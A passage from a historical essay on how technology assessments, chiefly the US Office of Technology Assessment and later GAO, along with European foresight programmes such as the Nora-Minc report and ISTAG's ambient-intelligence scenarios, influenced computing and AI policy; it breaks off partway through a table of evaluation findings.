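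The options Congress rejected are the best guide to what would have happened without the study. The new law protected data, electronic mail and cellular calls, all of which were in the September bills. It did not cover hidden cameras, which Kastenmeier had put in a separate bill that never passed, or create a data protection board. It also left out the radio link between a cordless telephone and its base, which Congress did not protect until 1994. Congress extended the computer crime law in 1986, as OTA had suggested, but it did so in a different bill, and OTA had mentioned the idea only briefly. OTA's options therefore mostly became law where the sponsors already agreed with them.

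Congress also weakened the protection of stored mail. The original bill would have required the government to get a warrant for any message in a mail company's computers. Under the final law it needed one only for messages up to 180 days old, and could often get older ones with a subpoena, which is easier to obtain. That probably seemed a small concession, since companies often kept copies for only about three months, as the Senate committee noted. Two decades later people were leaving years of correspondence on their providers' computers, and in 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the government needed a warrant for it even where the law required less. OTA's option of protecting mail equally at every stage would have lasted better.

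The law would probably have passed in much the same form without OTA, but the report gave the sponsors figures on federal surveillance and a respected, non-partisan statement that the old law no longer worked. Both were useful in 1985 and 1986, when the sponsors had to persuade colleagues who knew little about computer networks.

### The Computer Security Act

The Computer Security Act grew out of a dispute over who should protect the government's own computers. In September 1984 President Reagan signed a directive that gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the Defense Department, a leading role in protecting sensitive information, even if it was unclassified. Many members of Congress did not want an intelligence agency overseeing the computers of civilian departments. A 1985 House bill would have given more of the work to the National Bureau of Standards,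 a civilian agency. A stronger version, introduced in January 1987, became the Computer Security Act. The act made the bureau responsible for security standards for most unclassified federal systems, with technical advice from the NSA, and required agencies to identify sensitive systems, write security plans and train their staff.

OTA published two reports while Congress was considering the question. The first, *Federal Government Information Technology: Management, Security, and Congressional Oversight*, appeared in February 1986 and was part of the same assessment as the surveillance report. It was early enough to help the sponsors of the 1985 bill, but the bill was already before the House, and Reagan's directive had given them a much stronger reason to act.

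The second, OTA's *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data*, dealt with encryption and the division of work between the two agencies. Its advisory panel included people from RAND, IBM, a Californian criminal records bureau and an association of working women. OTA had promised in its surveillance report to publish a study of this subject in the winter of 1986–87, but *Defending Secrets* came out in October 1987, after the House had passed its bill in June. The Senate did not vote until December, so the report could still have reassured a few senators, but it was too late to shape the main provisions. Neither report had a clear direct influence on the act.

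OTA may have been more useful to Congress afterwards. In 1989 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (formerly the National Bureau of Standards) signed an agreement with the NSA on how they would work together. OTA returned to the subject in 1994 and concluded that the agreement gave the NSA more authority than Congress had intended, but Congress left it in place.

### Software for missile defence

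Congress used a 1985 spending law to order a study of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. OTA finished a classified version in 1987 and, after a dispute over what it could publish, released *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* in the spring of 1988.

The software would have had to track thousands of objects, distinguish warheads from decoys and assign weapons to them within minutes. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions, because that would require a nuclear attack. OTA judged that the system had a significant probability of failing catastrophically the first time it was used in a war. David Parnas, a software engineer, had made a similar argument when he resigned from a Pentagon advisory panel in 1985. The panel's remaining members replied that a looser design, with each group of weapons operating largely on its own, would make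 the software manageable.

The report is hard to connect to a decision. For several years before 1988, Congress had been giving the programme much less than Reagan requested, and members already had reasons to do so in the cost, the arms control treaties and the physics of the weapons. OTA's conclusion helped the critics, who could now cite an agency of Congress as well as individual scientists. The end of the Cold War then removed the threat the system was meant to counter. The United States never built it, so no one can say whether the forecast was right.

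### Encryption and the internet

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed Clipper, a standard encryption chip that would scramble telephone calls but leave a copy of each key with the government, so that officials with legal authority could unscramble the calls. Computer companies and civil liberties groups objected. They also wanted to end export controls that stopped American firms from selling strong encryption abroad.

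At the request of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs and a House subcommittee on telecommunications, OTA studied network security and published *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments* in September 1994. The follow-up paper, *Issue Update on Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments* (1995), explains that the controversy over the Clipper chip led OTA's staff to concentrate on how the government set encryption policy. The staff concluded that wider efforts to protect information on networks would fail without a settled encryption policy, and that Congress had a vital part in settling it. They also wanted the White House budget office to give federal agencies better guidance on security. That office issued new guidance in 1996, although it might well have done so without OTA.

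The Senate committee found the report useful enough to ask for more help, this time in preparing hearings and legislation. OTA held a workshop in December 1994 with people from banks, chemical companies, software firms and universities, and issued the follow-up in 1995, the year Congress closed the office. The work was sound, but Congress could not agree on what to do. Members introduced several encryption bills over the next few years but passed none that settled the question. Clipper failed mainly because hardly anyone wanted to buy it. The executive branch relaxed the export controls itself, most fully in January 2000, after years of pressure from industry and a series of lawsuits.

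OTA correctly expected ordinary people to depend on encryption for shopping, banking and correspondence, at a time when the internet had computers in just over 85 countries and most people had never used it. It was less accurate about who would do the work. The staff thought that responsibility for security was moving to the users of each computer, who would need better products. Those products did arrive, but browsers and telephones now encrypt most messages automatically, and few users know how the encryption works.

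### Reports without a bill

The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* counts about 750 assessments, background papers and other publications issued by OTA. Most did not coincide with a major law, and several of the early ones on computing had no visible effect on legislation.

*Computer-Based National Information Systems* (1981) surveyed the issues that large computer systems would raise, including privacy, security and society's dependence on them. OTA chose the right subjects, and Congress spent much of the next fifteen years on them. But the report was not tied to a particular decision. It also concentrated on systems that a single organisation or industry ran for a defined purpose, such as the banks' payment networks and the FBI's criminal records, and did not anticipate a public network that anyone could join and build on. Its main use may have been inside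 OTA, whose staff returned to several of its topics in the surveillance and security reports.

In 1982 OTA published the results of a workshop on the social effects of robots. The participants were concerned about lost jobs, retraining and competition from Japan, but they were there to help OTA decide what to study and had no proposal for Congress. A full report on factory automation followed in 1984. OTA expected the machines to hurt some regions and occupations without greatly raising national unemployment in the near future. This forecast was about right, since the number of American factory jobs stayed roughly level until about 2000. But it gave Congress little reason to pass a new law, because it meant the most alarming prediction was probably wrong.

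The 1985 report *Information Technology R&D* included a chapter on artificial intelligence, alongside others on computer design, software and fibre optics. DARPA had already started a large programme that included AI, so Congress did not need OTA's opinion on whether to begin one. Like most specialists at the time, OTA focused mainly on rule-based expert systems. The methods behind today's AI, which train large networks on data, were then marginal in the field.

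OTA made a better forecast about AI in its work on surveillance. Weingarten told Kastenmeier's subcommittee in written testimony that watching people had always been expensive because somebody had to listen to the tapes or look at the pictures, which limited surveillance mostly to particular suspects. He expected computers that could recognise speech and images to remove that limit and "essentially automate surveillance", especially as more information passed in digital form through a few central points. He also thought software might one day infer a speaker's stress or emotions.

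Computers can now do all of this, although their judgments of emotion are unreliable. The 1986 act did not address automated surveillance. Its sponsors wanted to settle when someone could intercept a message, and their coalition agreed on that much. Weingarten gave no date for his forecast and proposed no separate rule for automated surveillance, so even a sympathetic member of Congress would have had nothing to add to the bill.

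## Why Congress closed OTA and what has replaced it

OTA issued its follow-up paper on encryption in 1995, while Congress was deciding whether to keep the office open. Republicans had won both houses in November 1994, the House for the first time in forty years, and wanted to shrink the government, including Congress's own agencies. OTA was one of the smallest, with a 1995 budget of $21.3 million, less than one percent of what Congress spent on itself. The law capped OTA's permanent staff at 143, though the office also relied heavily on contractors.

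### The 1996 budget

Ron Packard, the California Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's own spending, proposed ending OTA's funding, a step he called "legislative rightsizing". He did not attack OTA's work, and told the House that its staff were "good, solid professionals". He argued that GAO and the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions on every subject, could do the same job. The House Appropriations Committee added that the National Academy of Sciences, universities and private institutes could fill any gaps.

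Some Republicans wanted to save part of OTA. Amo Houghton of New York offered an amendment to move most of its analysts and money to the Congressional Research Service (CRS). Henry Hyde of Illinois, who supported him, said this would cut 50 of 190 jobs and reduce the budget from $22 million to $15 million. The House probably adopted such a transfer. CRS writes in its history of OTA that the amendment did not pass, but it also quotes a 1995 report by the Senate Appropriations Committee, which was working from the House's bill and said the House had adopted a transfer of this kind. The committee rejected the transfer because it thought a merger would harm CRS, and an attempt to save OTA on the Senate floor also failed.

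President Clinton vetoed the bill in October because he objected to Congress taking care of its own business before the public's, not because he wanted to save OTA. He called it "a disciplined bill." Congress passed the same text again, and it became law in November, with $3.6 million to pay for the closure. OTA had already closed at the end of September. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the office, so OTA still exists in law but has no money, board or staff.

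### The charges against OTA

The most common complaint was that OTA was slow. Robert Walker, a Republican who chaired the House science committee in 1995, later wrote that its reports often came well after decisions had been made. Defenders answered that OTA's staff gave briefings, testimony and informal advice while a study was under way. Both sides were right about the surveillance study. It came out after the privacy bills, but Kastenmeier had its survey results early.

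Packard's charge of duplication was weaker. Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had sat on OTA's board since 1987, told the Senate that 58 percent of OTA's staff had doctorates, compared with 4 percent at GAO, and that GAO relied on OTA for the technical parts of its own studies. Daniel Inouye, a Democrat from Hawaii, warned that the other agencies were likely to face budget cuts or extra duties themselves. Later events supported them. GAO published its first technology assessment in 2002, and only as a trial. It would not have needed a trial if it had been doing the same work in 1995.

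The charge of bias dated from OTA's early years. By 1977 the first director had resigned, the Republican vice-chairman of the board had quit, and a *New York Times* columnist had accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. Board members had their own aides working in the office. The board then stopped taking part in hiring and in choosing advisory panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, tried to keep OTA out of partisan fights.

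OTA's director, John Gibbons, could not keep the agency out of the argument over missile defence. In 1984 OTA published a paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, on space-based weapons that would destroy missiles. Carter thought a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to serve as a basis for policy. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, and experts from its missile defence office and from Los Alamos National Laboratory disputed its accuracy. Gibbons asked three analysts to review it. They praised it and advised against withdrawing it, and he refused the Pentagon's request.

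The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected that the three reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defence. It accused OTA of disclosing sensitive information and of caring more about discrediting Reagan's plan than about balance. But in the same paper, Heritage said that OTA performed an important function and checked its work about as carefully as GAO did. Senator Jesse Helms went further, saying in 1988 that OTA was "obsessed" with proving the plan wrong. Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, defended OTA in 2016, saying it could see the technology wouldn't work as claimed, "so they said so".

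### Party politics or too few users

*What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) blames the closure on Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House in 1995. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) quotes two magazine writers who say that Gingrich "particularly despised" the office, partly because it had cast doubt on conservative ideas. OTA lost its funding in the first budget the new majority wrote, which is consistent with this explanation. In the same year, Congress stopped funding the Administrative Conference of the United States, another small advisory body, which studied federal agencies' procedures.

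Anger over missile defence cannot fully explain the closure, though. Republicans controlled the Senate when Carter's paper came out, yet OTA's budget, adjusted for inflation, did not peak until 1992. Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked at OTA, wrote in 1995 that the office was small and "got lost in the dust" of a rush to cut spending. Thirty years later he told Duffany that its prominent work on subjects such as missile defence had got it into trouble. Both accounts can be true, because determined opponents can close an agency more easily when few other people notice.

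Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists argues that OTA closed because too few members of Congress ever used it. Using terms from Cash and colleagues, she says it had credibility and legitimacy but never salience. OTA's rules support her argument, because only a committee chairman, the board or the director could start a study, and an ordinary member had no direct way to ask for one. In 1995, the House did not even appoint its members of the board.

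Most members of Congress apparently did not miss OTA after it closed. The National Academies had been producing about 22 reports for each two-year Congress. That number rose to 59 in 1997–98, then fell back to about its old level by 2001–02. The Academies' slowness may have discouraged some requests, since their studies took eighteen months on average, plus six to nine months to arrange a contract. But nobody introduced a bill to revive OTA between 1997 and 2000.

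Several committee chairmen had made good use of OTA, but demand for its work had long been weak. In 1979 Jim Sasser, the Democrat in charge of OTA's budget in the Senate, passed on complaints from colleagues that its reports were mediocre and mostly went unused. The office survived for another sixteen years. Weak demand made OTA easy to close, but it closed in 1995 because the majority in Congress had changed. It would probably have stayed open if the Democrats had kept the House.

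### GAO's technology assessments

The agencies Packard named were slow to take over OTA's work. The research service broke up its science division in 1999 and moved many of the analysts into units that covered subjects such as energy and health. Peter Blair, a former OTA official who wrote a book about the office, thought this weakened the service's coverage of science policy, but the service's managers thought it improved their advice.

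In 2001 Congress told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment. Three senators asked for a study of border control, and GAO chose biometrics, which identify people by features such as fingerprints. It consulted 35 outside experts, including privacy specialists, and published the result in November 2002. In 2004 the House rejected a proposal to give GAO $30 million for an assessment centre, and in 2007 Congress settled on $2.5 million. GAO had published 16 assessments by the end of 2019, with none between April 2005 and July 2010.

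At Congress's request, GAO created a larger Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in 2019. The team grew from 49 people at the start to 116 by 2021, and 32 of its staff held doctorates in July 2022 (GAO 2022). That is roughly a quarter of the staff, less than half of OTA's share. According to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), the team has produced 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers, and it held more than 90 technical consultations with Congress in 2024.

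Much of GAO's recent technology work concerns AI. GAO assessed the technology in general in 2018 and its use in drug development in 2019, and in 2021 issued a framework to help federal managers use AI responsibly. GAO staff wrote in The Hill that the White House had included the framework in its guidance to agencies, and that their training sessions on AI oversight had reached more than 500 congressional staff. In May 2026, GAO published a method for judging how well the United States competes in AI, as Edwards reported in *GAO Unveils Framework to Assess AI Competitiveness* (2026). GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) covers attacks as well as defences. One example is a hacker's test laboratory in which several AI agents tried malicious code against different security products.

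GAO still mainly audits agencies, checking whether they are doing their jobs. For example, its October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence* examines how the Defense Department applies its own rules on responsible AI. It recommends that the department's chief AI officer define people's roles and decide how often a coordinating group should meet. OTA would more likely have studied what military AI might do and which laws it might require.

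These totals measure how much GAO produced, not whether its work changed any legislation. Congressional negotiators praised GAO in 2017 for reviewing draft bills, yet the one example they gave of its technical support was help with the Capitol Police's radios. The effect of GAO's AI framework on White House guidance is easier to trace, but that guidance is for the executive branch.

The team's position is also insecure. Congress has never given GAO a specific legal duty to assess technology and gives it instructions in reports on the annual budget. In 2025 the House Republicans' spending bill would have cut GAO's budget by 49 percent. Gene Dodaro, then GAO's head, warned that the agency would lose 63 percent of its staff and have to curtail its investment in science and technology. The team survived, and GAO lists emerging technology as one of five priorities in its 2026 budget request. But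 GAO also investigates the executive branch, so Congress could also lose its technology assessments in a dispute over those audits.

### Could Congress absorb more advice?

In 2018 Congress asked for a study of whether it needed a separate source of scientific advice. The Congressional Research Service hired the National Academy of Public Administration, which reported in October 2019. The Academy found that committee staff had fallen by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015, and that Congress held 63 percent fewer hearings in 2015–16 than in 1979–80. It concluded that Congress needed more technical advice and more people who could understand and use it.

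The Academy wanted GAO to expand its assessments and the research service to answer more questions quickly. It also proposed a science and technology adviser for Congress, who would help committees recruit specialists and watch for new developments. It did not evaluate reopening OTA. Michael McCord, a panel member, explained that Congress had chosen not to reopen the office for 25 years and questioned whether support for a new one would last. Two advocacy groups, the Lincoln Network and Demand Progress, replied that the proposal for an adviser lacked detail. They also doubted that GAO's culture could adapt to questions about values and the distant future.

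### Attempts to bring OTA back

| Year | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Bill authorising $20 million a year (Holt) | 87 cosponsors; no action |
| 2003 | Similar bill (Holt) | 65 cosponsors; no action |
| 2007 | $25 million a year, as part of an energy bill (Hagel) | No action |
| 2011, 2014 | Amendments for $2.5 million (Holt) | House rejected both |
| 2016 | Amendment for $2.5 million (Takano) | House rejected it, 179–223 |
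| 2016, 2018 | Resolutions in favour of reopening OTA (Foster) | 14 and 21 cosponsors; no action |
| 2017, 2018 | Amendments to fund OTA (Takano) | House rejected both |
| 2019 | $6 million in the House spending bill for 2020 | Final law left it out |
| 2019 | Bill to rename and reform OTA (Takano; Tillis in the Senate) | 51 House cosponsors; no action |
| 2021–22 | Takano's bill again | 31 cosponsors; no action |
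| 2023–24 | Takano's bill again | 11 cosponsors; no action |
| 2025 | Letter from 34 House Democrats asking for $6 million | No funding |
| 2026 | Bill for a Congressional Office of Technology (Takano) | Pending |

The sponsors asked for much less money after 2007, but the House agreed only once, in 2019, and Congress never appropriated the money. The number of House cosponsors also fell from 87 to 11, even as technology became a larger part of Congress's work. Party explains some of this, since only one of the 51 cosponsors in 2019 was a Republican. But most House Democrats did not cosponsor either, which fits Goldman's view that demand is the harder problem.

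### The 2026 bill

Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced the latest bill on 29 October 2026 with three other Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte of California. Sean Casten of Illinois says in the sponsors' announcement that he can judge energy technologies but cannot claim the same expertise in cybersecurity (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026).

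According to Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks. It would report on important trends in science and technology, and could borrow scientists and engineers from universities and industry for up to a year. The bill would also require it to coordinate with GAO and the research service to avoid repeating their work. The 2019 version would also have gone further than the 1972 law by letting any member request an assessment and letting staff brief members or help them draft laws without waiting for the board. Those changes were meant to address the complaint that OTA served only a few chairmen.

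A two-week deadline would address the complaint that OTA was too slow, but it would leave no time for the panels and outside reviews that made OTA's reports credible. The Federation of American Scientists says in *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* that the office would write long assessments as well as quick answers. Doing both would be difficult on a small budget. The bill doesn't specify an amount, and the $6 million that members last requested is less than a fifth of OTA's 1995 budget after inflation. The research service also already provides quick answers, so critics could again complain of duplication.

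Supporters of OTA think AI has made the need for it more urgent. Kate Kohn, in the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), points out that lobbyists for AI companies are circulating their own draft laws in Congress. One draft would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of very large damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Kohn wants Congress to have its own experts to judge such proposals. Senator Edward Bartlett made a similar complaint in 1963, that committees got their advice from the scientists who would spend the money.

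GAO is less convinced that Congress needs another agency. Its chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, said in 2025 that GAO could already meet "almost any" congressional need in science and technology. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created, also prefers to build on existing institutions. In July 2026 it was seeking sponsors for two draft bills. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* would write GAO's science team into law for ten years, with $13.4 million a year. The *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would create the adviser that the National Academy of Public Administration recommended.

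Takano's bill, which Will reported on in early November 2026, will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, and a member will then have to introduce it again. Congress could also reopen OTA without a new law by funding it and appointing a board. In 2009, it revived the Administrative Conference in much the same way, with a $1.5 million appropriation, fourteen years after cutting off its funds.

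## European foresight programmes: from the Nora-Minc report to ambient intelligence

In the 1970s, European governments began to commission broad studies of the future of computing. OTA wrote for legislators, but most of the European studies went to presidents, ministers or the European Commission, who could start a programme more easily than a divided Congress could pass a law. These clients also heard from advisers with a strong interest in the result, such as telephone administrations and large electronics firms, which often had their own plans ready. It is therefore hard to tell how much difference a study made.

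### Computers joined to telephones

In December 1976 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing asked Simon Nora, a senior finance ministry inspector, how France should encourage and control the spread of computers. Nora only had to define the task for a later commission, but by January 1978 he and a younger inspector, Alain Minc, had written a whole national policy. Specialists volunteered papers, which Nora told the president produced franker opinions than a formal commission would have, but left out subjects that interested none of them.

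*The Computerization of Society* (Nora and Minc, 1980), the English edition of the Nora-Minc report, begins by describing a change in who could use computers. Computers had been expensive machines for large organisations, but small, cheap ones linked by telephone lines and satellites would bring computing to small firms, town halls and homes. Nora and Minc called this combination of computers and telecommunications *télématique*, or telematics. They compared it to electricity, except that it would carry "information, i.e., power".

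Nora and Minc expected offices to need fewer workers at first. More productive firms could then sell more abroad, which would let the government stimulate demand at home and create other jobs. The timing would be difficult, because raising productivity too fast would bring high unemployment, and stimulating demand too fast would bring a trade deficit. Networks could give small firms and local councils information that only large organisations had, or they could make French society even more centralised. Nora and Minc thought the outcome would depend more on politics than on the technology.

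Nora and Minc worried most about IBM, the dominant maker of large computers. They expected the company to start running communications networks and to make it easy for French users to rely on American data banks. They thought a country that let foreigners organise its stored knowledge would lose some control of its own culture.

Nora and Minc proposed using the telephone monopoly as a counterweight to IBM. If telephone administrations in several countries agreed on common rules for exchanging data, customers could connect any manufacturer's computer to the network and would depend less on IBM. The French administration had 130,000 employees but little experience of competing for customers. Nora and Minc wanted to separate it from the postal service and make it a national company. They also wanted a communications ministry to coordinate telephones, broadcasting and satellites.

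The forecast about IBM was wrong. IBM and two partners did start a satellite network for business data, but it lost money and IBM had given it up by the mid-1980s.

### Did the report lead to Minitel?

From 1983 the telephone administration gave away millions of small terminals called Minitels. People used them to look up telephone numbers, book travel, check their bank accounts and chat with strangers. The dates in Resendem's *Quelques jalons concernant la naissance et le développement de la télématique*, a detailed French chronology, suggest a more complicated story than the usual account of how the system came about. In that account, which IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel* repeats, Nora and Minc's vision impressed the country's leaders, who had engineers build the system.

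| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 1976 | The telephone administration's laboratory proposes trials of computer services in the home |
| December 1976 | Giscard asks Nora for a report |
| September 1977 | The administration asks Alain Bernard, one of its staff, to study home services |
| 20 January 1978 | Nora and Minc deliver their report |
| 27 January 1978 | Bernard proposes an electronic telephone directory and a full-scale trial of other services |
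| 1 June 1978 | Gérard Théry, the head of the administration, orders a trial at Vélizy, near Versailles |
| 6 December 1978 | Ministers make telematics a national priority and approve trials at Vélizy and in Brittany |

Bernard had been working on his proposal for about four months when Nora and Minc delivered their report, so he can't have got the idea from the published version. The influence may even have run the other way. The OECD wrote in 1998 that Nora and Minc had expanded on a telematics plan that Théry had suggested first. Nora and Minc also cited market studies that Théry's administration had commissioned.

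Still, ministers did not approve the trials until eleven months after the report. *The Era of Fragmentation, Part 3* (2020), a historical essay, argues that Théry had been more interested in fax machines until Nora and Minc made home terminals seem like the start of a national revival. His plan for a national fax service never got the same backing. This is decent evidence of the report's influence, although ministers also discussed a consumer fax machine in November 1978.

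Britain's telephone service opened a similar system in 1979, Prestel, which never reached 100,000 subscribers. France had more than 3 million terminals by 1987. Britain had no equivalent of the Nora-Minc report, but it also expected customers to pay for their equipment. Giving the terminals away was the French telephone administration's idea, and it probably mattered more than anything Nora and Minc wrote.

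Opponents also strongly influenced the final shape of Minitel. In July 1980 Giscard and his ministers considered installing 30 million terminals by 1992, but put off the decision. Regional newspapers feared for their future, and in October two members of parliament proposed an amendment to cut 500 million francs from the trials, which they withdrew when the government promised a commission to oversee the work. After the Socialists took office in 1981, their telecommunications minister said only volunteers should get a terminal. In the same speech, which the history site Histelfrance (2025) reproduces, he said he strongly favoured telematics and credited Nora and Minc with the word.

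The word *télématique* is the clearest trace of Nora and Minc's influence. Their report sold 13,500 copies in its first month and 125,000 in ten years. In *Le rapport « Nora-Minc ». Histoire d'un best-seller*, Walliser (1989) attributes these sales to the report's brilliant writing and reassuring conclusions, and asks whether anyone really heeded it.

Nora and Minc had less success with their proposals for reorganisation. They never got the communications ministry they proposed, and France did not fully separate its postal and telephone services until 1991. The government had decided to set up a company to run Transpac, the public data network, before they finished their report. Their influence on Minitel was therefore indirect. They probably helped Théry get more money and political support, and get them sooner, for something his staff already wanted to build.

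Minitel did not revive French industry as hoped. By 1990 it had 5.6 million terminals and nearly 15,000 services, but most service providers used American computers. In 1994 more French households bought something through Minitel than American households did through the internet. In 1997 the prime minister, Lionel Jospin, asked France Télécom to help the country catch up on the internet.

### FAST and the twelve companies

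In the mid-1970s a group led by the British politician Wayland Kennet advised the European Community to set up a permanent forecasting institute. Member governments would agree only to a five-year experiment. In 1978 they approved FAST (Forecasting and Assessment in Science and Technology), which had about ten staff inside the European Commission and a budget of just over 4 million units of account, the forerunner of the ecu and the euro. FAST commissioned outside institutes to study employment, the information society and the uses of biology. Its researchers were at least as interested in how people would live and work with computers as in the computers themselves.

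Around 1980 Étienne Davignon, the commissioner for industry, began meeting the heads of Europe's twelve largest electronics and computer firms, including Siemens, Philips, Thomson, Olivetti and ICL. The firms were losing ground to American and Japanese competitors, and Davignon wanted them to do research together. Their specialists helped write the plan for ESPRIT, a programme of joint research on chips, software, office systems, factory automation and advanced information processing, which included knowledge-based AI.

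The Commission outlined ESPRIT to governments in May 1982. A pilot began in 1983, and the governments approved the main programme in February 1984. The Community provided 750 million ecus over five years, well over a hundred times FAST's budget, and the participants were to contribute the same amount.

ESPRIT would almost certainly have gone ahead without FAST, which delivered its main conclusions late in 1982, after the Commission had presented the programme's outline. FAST's staff could have influenced Davignon earlier, since he took charge of research as well as industry in 1981, but they could only offer him arguments he already had. He still needed the consent of national governments, and the British and West German ones were reluctant to pay. ESPRIT could hardly have gone ahead without the twelve firms, which could lobby their own ministers and promise to pay half the cost and do the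 work.

FAST had more influence on biotechnology, where the firms were less organised. The Commission drew on its work for a biotechnology strategy in 1983. Mark Cantley, who had studied the subject at FAST, later ran the unit that coordinated the Commission's biotechnology policy. This is good evidence that FAST influenced policy indirectly, but it left nothing comparable in computing.

ESPRIT helped firms and universities learn to work with partners abroad, much as the Alvey programme did within Britain, but it was not a commercial success despite having the right backers. In 1990 Fujitsu bought most of ICL, one of the twelve companies that had backed ESPRIT, and Siemens took over Nixdorf, another of the twelve.

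### The British panels

William Waldegrave, the British science minister, announced the Technology Foresight Programme in 1993. He wanted researchers and companies to agree on the fields where public research could help the economy most. The Office of Science and Technology, then part of the Cabinet Office, set up fifteen panels of business people, academics and officials. Each covered a sector, such as energy, retailing, communications, or information technology and electronics.

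In the autumn of 1994 the organisers sent a Delphi survey with about 1,200 statements to more than 8,000 people, and fewer than a third answered the first round. The panels had only a few months to finish, and many had drafted much of their reports before they saw the results. The survey therefore probably changed few of their conclusions.

The panels made more than 300 recommendations. In May 1995 a steering group under the government's chief scientific adviser reduced them to 27 research priorities. Those on computing and communications included software engineering, multimedia, security and privacy, computer models of complex systems, and easier ways for people to communicate with machines. Few computer scientists would have objected to any of these, and the list was so broad that a research council could support most of it by continuing its existing work.

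The clearest example of new funding was a competition called the Foresight Challenge. The government contributed about £30 million, and companies and other partners contributed roughly twice as much. The competition covered all fields, and the government's share equalled between 2 and 3 percent of one year's science budget. The panels directly influenced this spending, since a competition to carry out their priorities would not have existed without them. The research councils also said they had adjusted their programmes to the priorities, but they may only have relabelled existing projects.

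Two months after the steering group reported, the government moved the Office of Science and Technology to the Department of Trade and Industry, where the office found it harder to press other departments to act on the results. A second round of panels began in 1999 and was less successful, according to Cassingena Harper. The sponsors at first wanted to measure its results with a set of indicators, but they chose a gentler approach because the participants were unpaid volunteers and might have found the questions intrusive. In 2002 the office replaced the panels with a few larger projects, including those on flooding and cognitive systems that Dunleavy and colleagues later reviewed.

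### Maria's business trip

By the late 1990s the European Commission was spending far more on computing research than it had under ESPRIT, and ISTAG, an advisory group with members from industry and universities, helped set the direction. In 1999 ISTAG proposed that Europe work towards "ambient intelligence", a term from work at Philips the year before. The term meant surroundings full of small, connected computers that recognise people and respond to them without being told what to do.

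ISTAG worked with the Commission's research institute in Seville on four scenarios set in 2010, which it published in February 2001. In one of them, a businesswoman, Maria, flies to a country in the Far East with only hand luggage. A device on her wrist has replaced her laptop, telephone and organiser, and it handles the identity checks as she walks through immigration. Her hire car unlocks as she approaches, starts without a key and guides her through the traffic. Her hotel room adjusts the temperature, lighting and music to her taste. She talks to her daughter on a video wall, and later controls how much of her presentation different members of the audience can see.

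The scenario was meant to show which technologies researchers would have to develop, such as tiny sensors, wireless networks that connect automatically, speech recognition and reliable security. It was partly right as a forecast. By 2010 many people carried one device that did the work of several, though they kept it in a pocket, and keyless cars and satellite navigation were common. But almost nobody could walk through immigration without stopping, and hotel rooms did not adjust automatically to each guest. American and Asian companies made most of the successful devices, although the Commission had wanted European companies to do so.

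The Commission then took up the vision in its Sixth Framework Programme, its main research programme for 2002 to 2006. The first work programme for information technology, which set out what researchers could apply for, named ambient intelligence as the overall aim. It described computers and networks built into everyday surroundings, with the user at the centre. A later call invited projects on "ambient assisted living", technology to help old people stay in their homes. That work grew into a separate European programme in 2008.

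ISTAG's proposal came first, and its influence is clear in the documents. The scenarios did not bring in more money, since the information technology part of the Sixth Framework Programme had about €3.6 billion, almost the same as in the previous programme. But they influenced how the Commission described its goals and probably how it divided some of the funds. Much of the research on mobile networks and embedded chips would have gone ahead anyway, because European telephone and electronics companies wanted it. Applicants also had good reason to add the words "ambient intelligence" to proposals they would have written regardless.

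ISTAG knew that people might dislike being surrounded by sensors, and its report discussed trust and privacy. But in the scenario about Maria, her devices nearly always work and nobody misuses her data. In 2005 and 2006 the Commission paid for a project called SWAMI (Safeguards in a World of Ambient Intelligence) to look at what could go wrong. Researchers from Germany, Finland, Belgium, Britain and the Seville institute wrote four "dark scenarios" and analysed the technology and law behind each one.

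One SWAMI scenario is about a company that collects personal data from sensors and sells profiles to employers, insurers and governments. Some employees steal a large part of the data. The directors want to keep the theft secret because their business depends on trust, but it comes out and they end up in court. The researchers used the story to ask who should have to tell the victims, and what people could do if a false profile cost them a job. The danger was already real, as the American data broker ChoicePoint had admitted in February 2005 that criminals had obtained records on about 145,000 people.

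SWAMI had less effect on policy than ISTAG, at least at first. ISTAG's client was about to write a work programme and needed a theme. SWAMI recommended new legal safeguards, but the Commission did not propose a major reform of data protection until 2012. Two SWAMI researchers, David Wright and Paul De Hert, later edited a book on privacy impact assessments, in which an organisation examines the risks of a system before using it. The European Union's 2016 data protection regulation made a form of these assessments compulsory for high-risk uses of data. SWAMI may have contributed a little to that, but several countries already used such assessments, and regulators had their own reasons for wanting them.

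### What evaluators have found

By the 2000s governments had funded enough foresight programmes that some wanted to know what the spending had achieved. In *The impact of foresight on innovation policy-making*, Havas, Schartinger and Weber (2010) compared evaluations of programmes in Britain, Sweden, Hungary and Malta. They looked at whether foresight had informed policy-makers, advised them on a particular strategy, or made a policy easier to carry out because the people affected had already discussed it. They found most evidence for the first effect and little for the other two.

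| Country | Programme | How evaluators studied it | Main effects they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Projects from 2002 | Formal study by a Manchester University institute, with evidence from participants and project teams | New contacts, recognition for the topics, new work within existing programmes |
| Sweden | Second round, 2002–2004 | International team, a year after it ended | Personal networks and debates for young people; little sign of influence on decisions |
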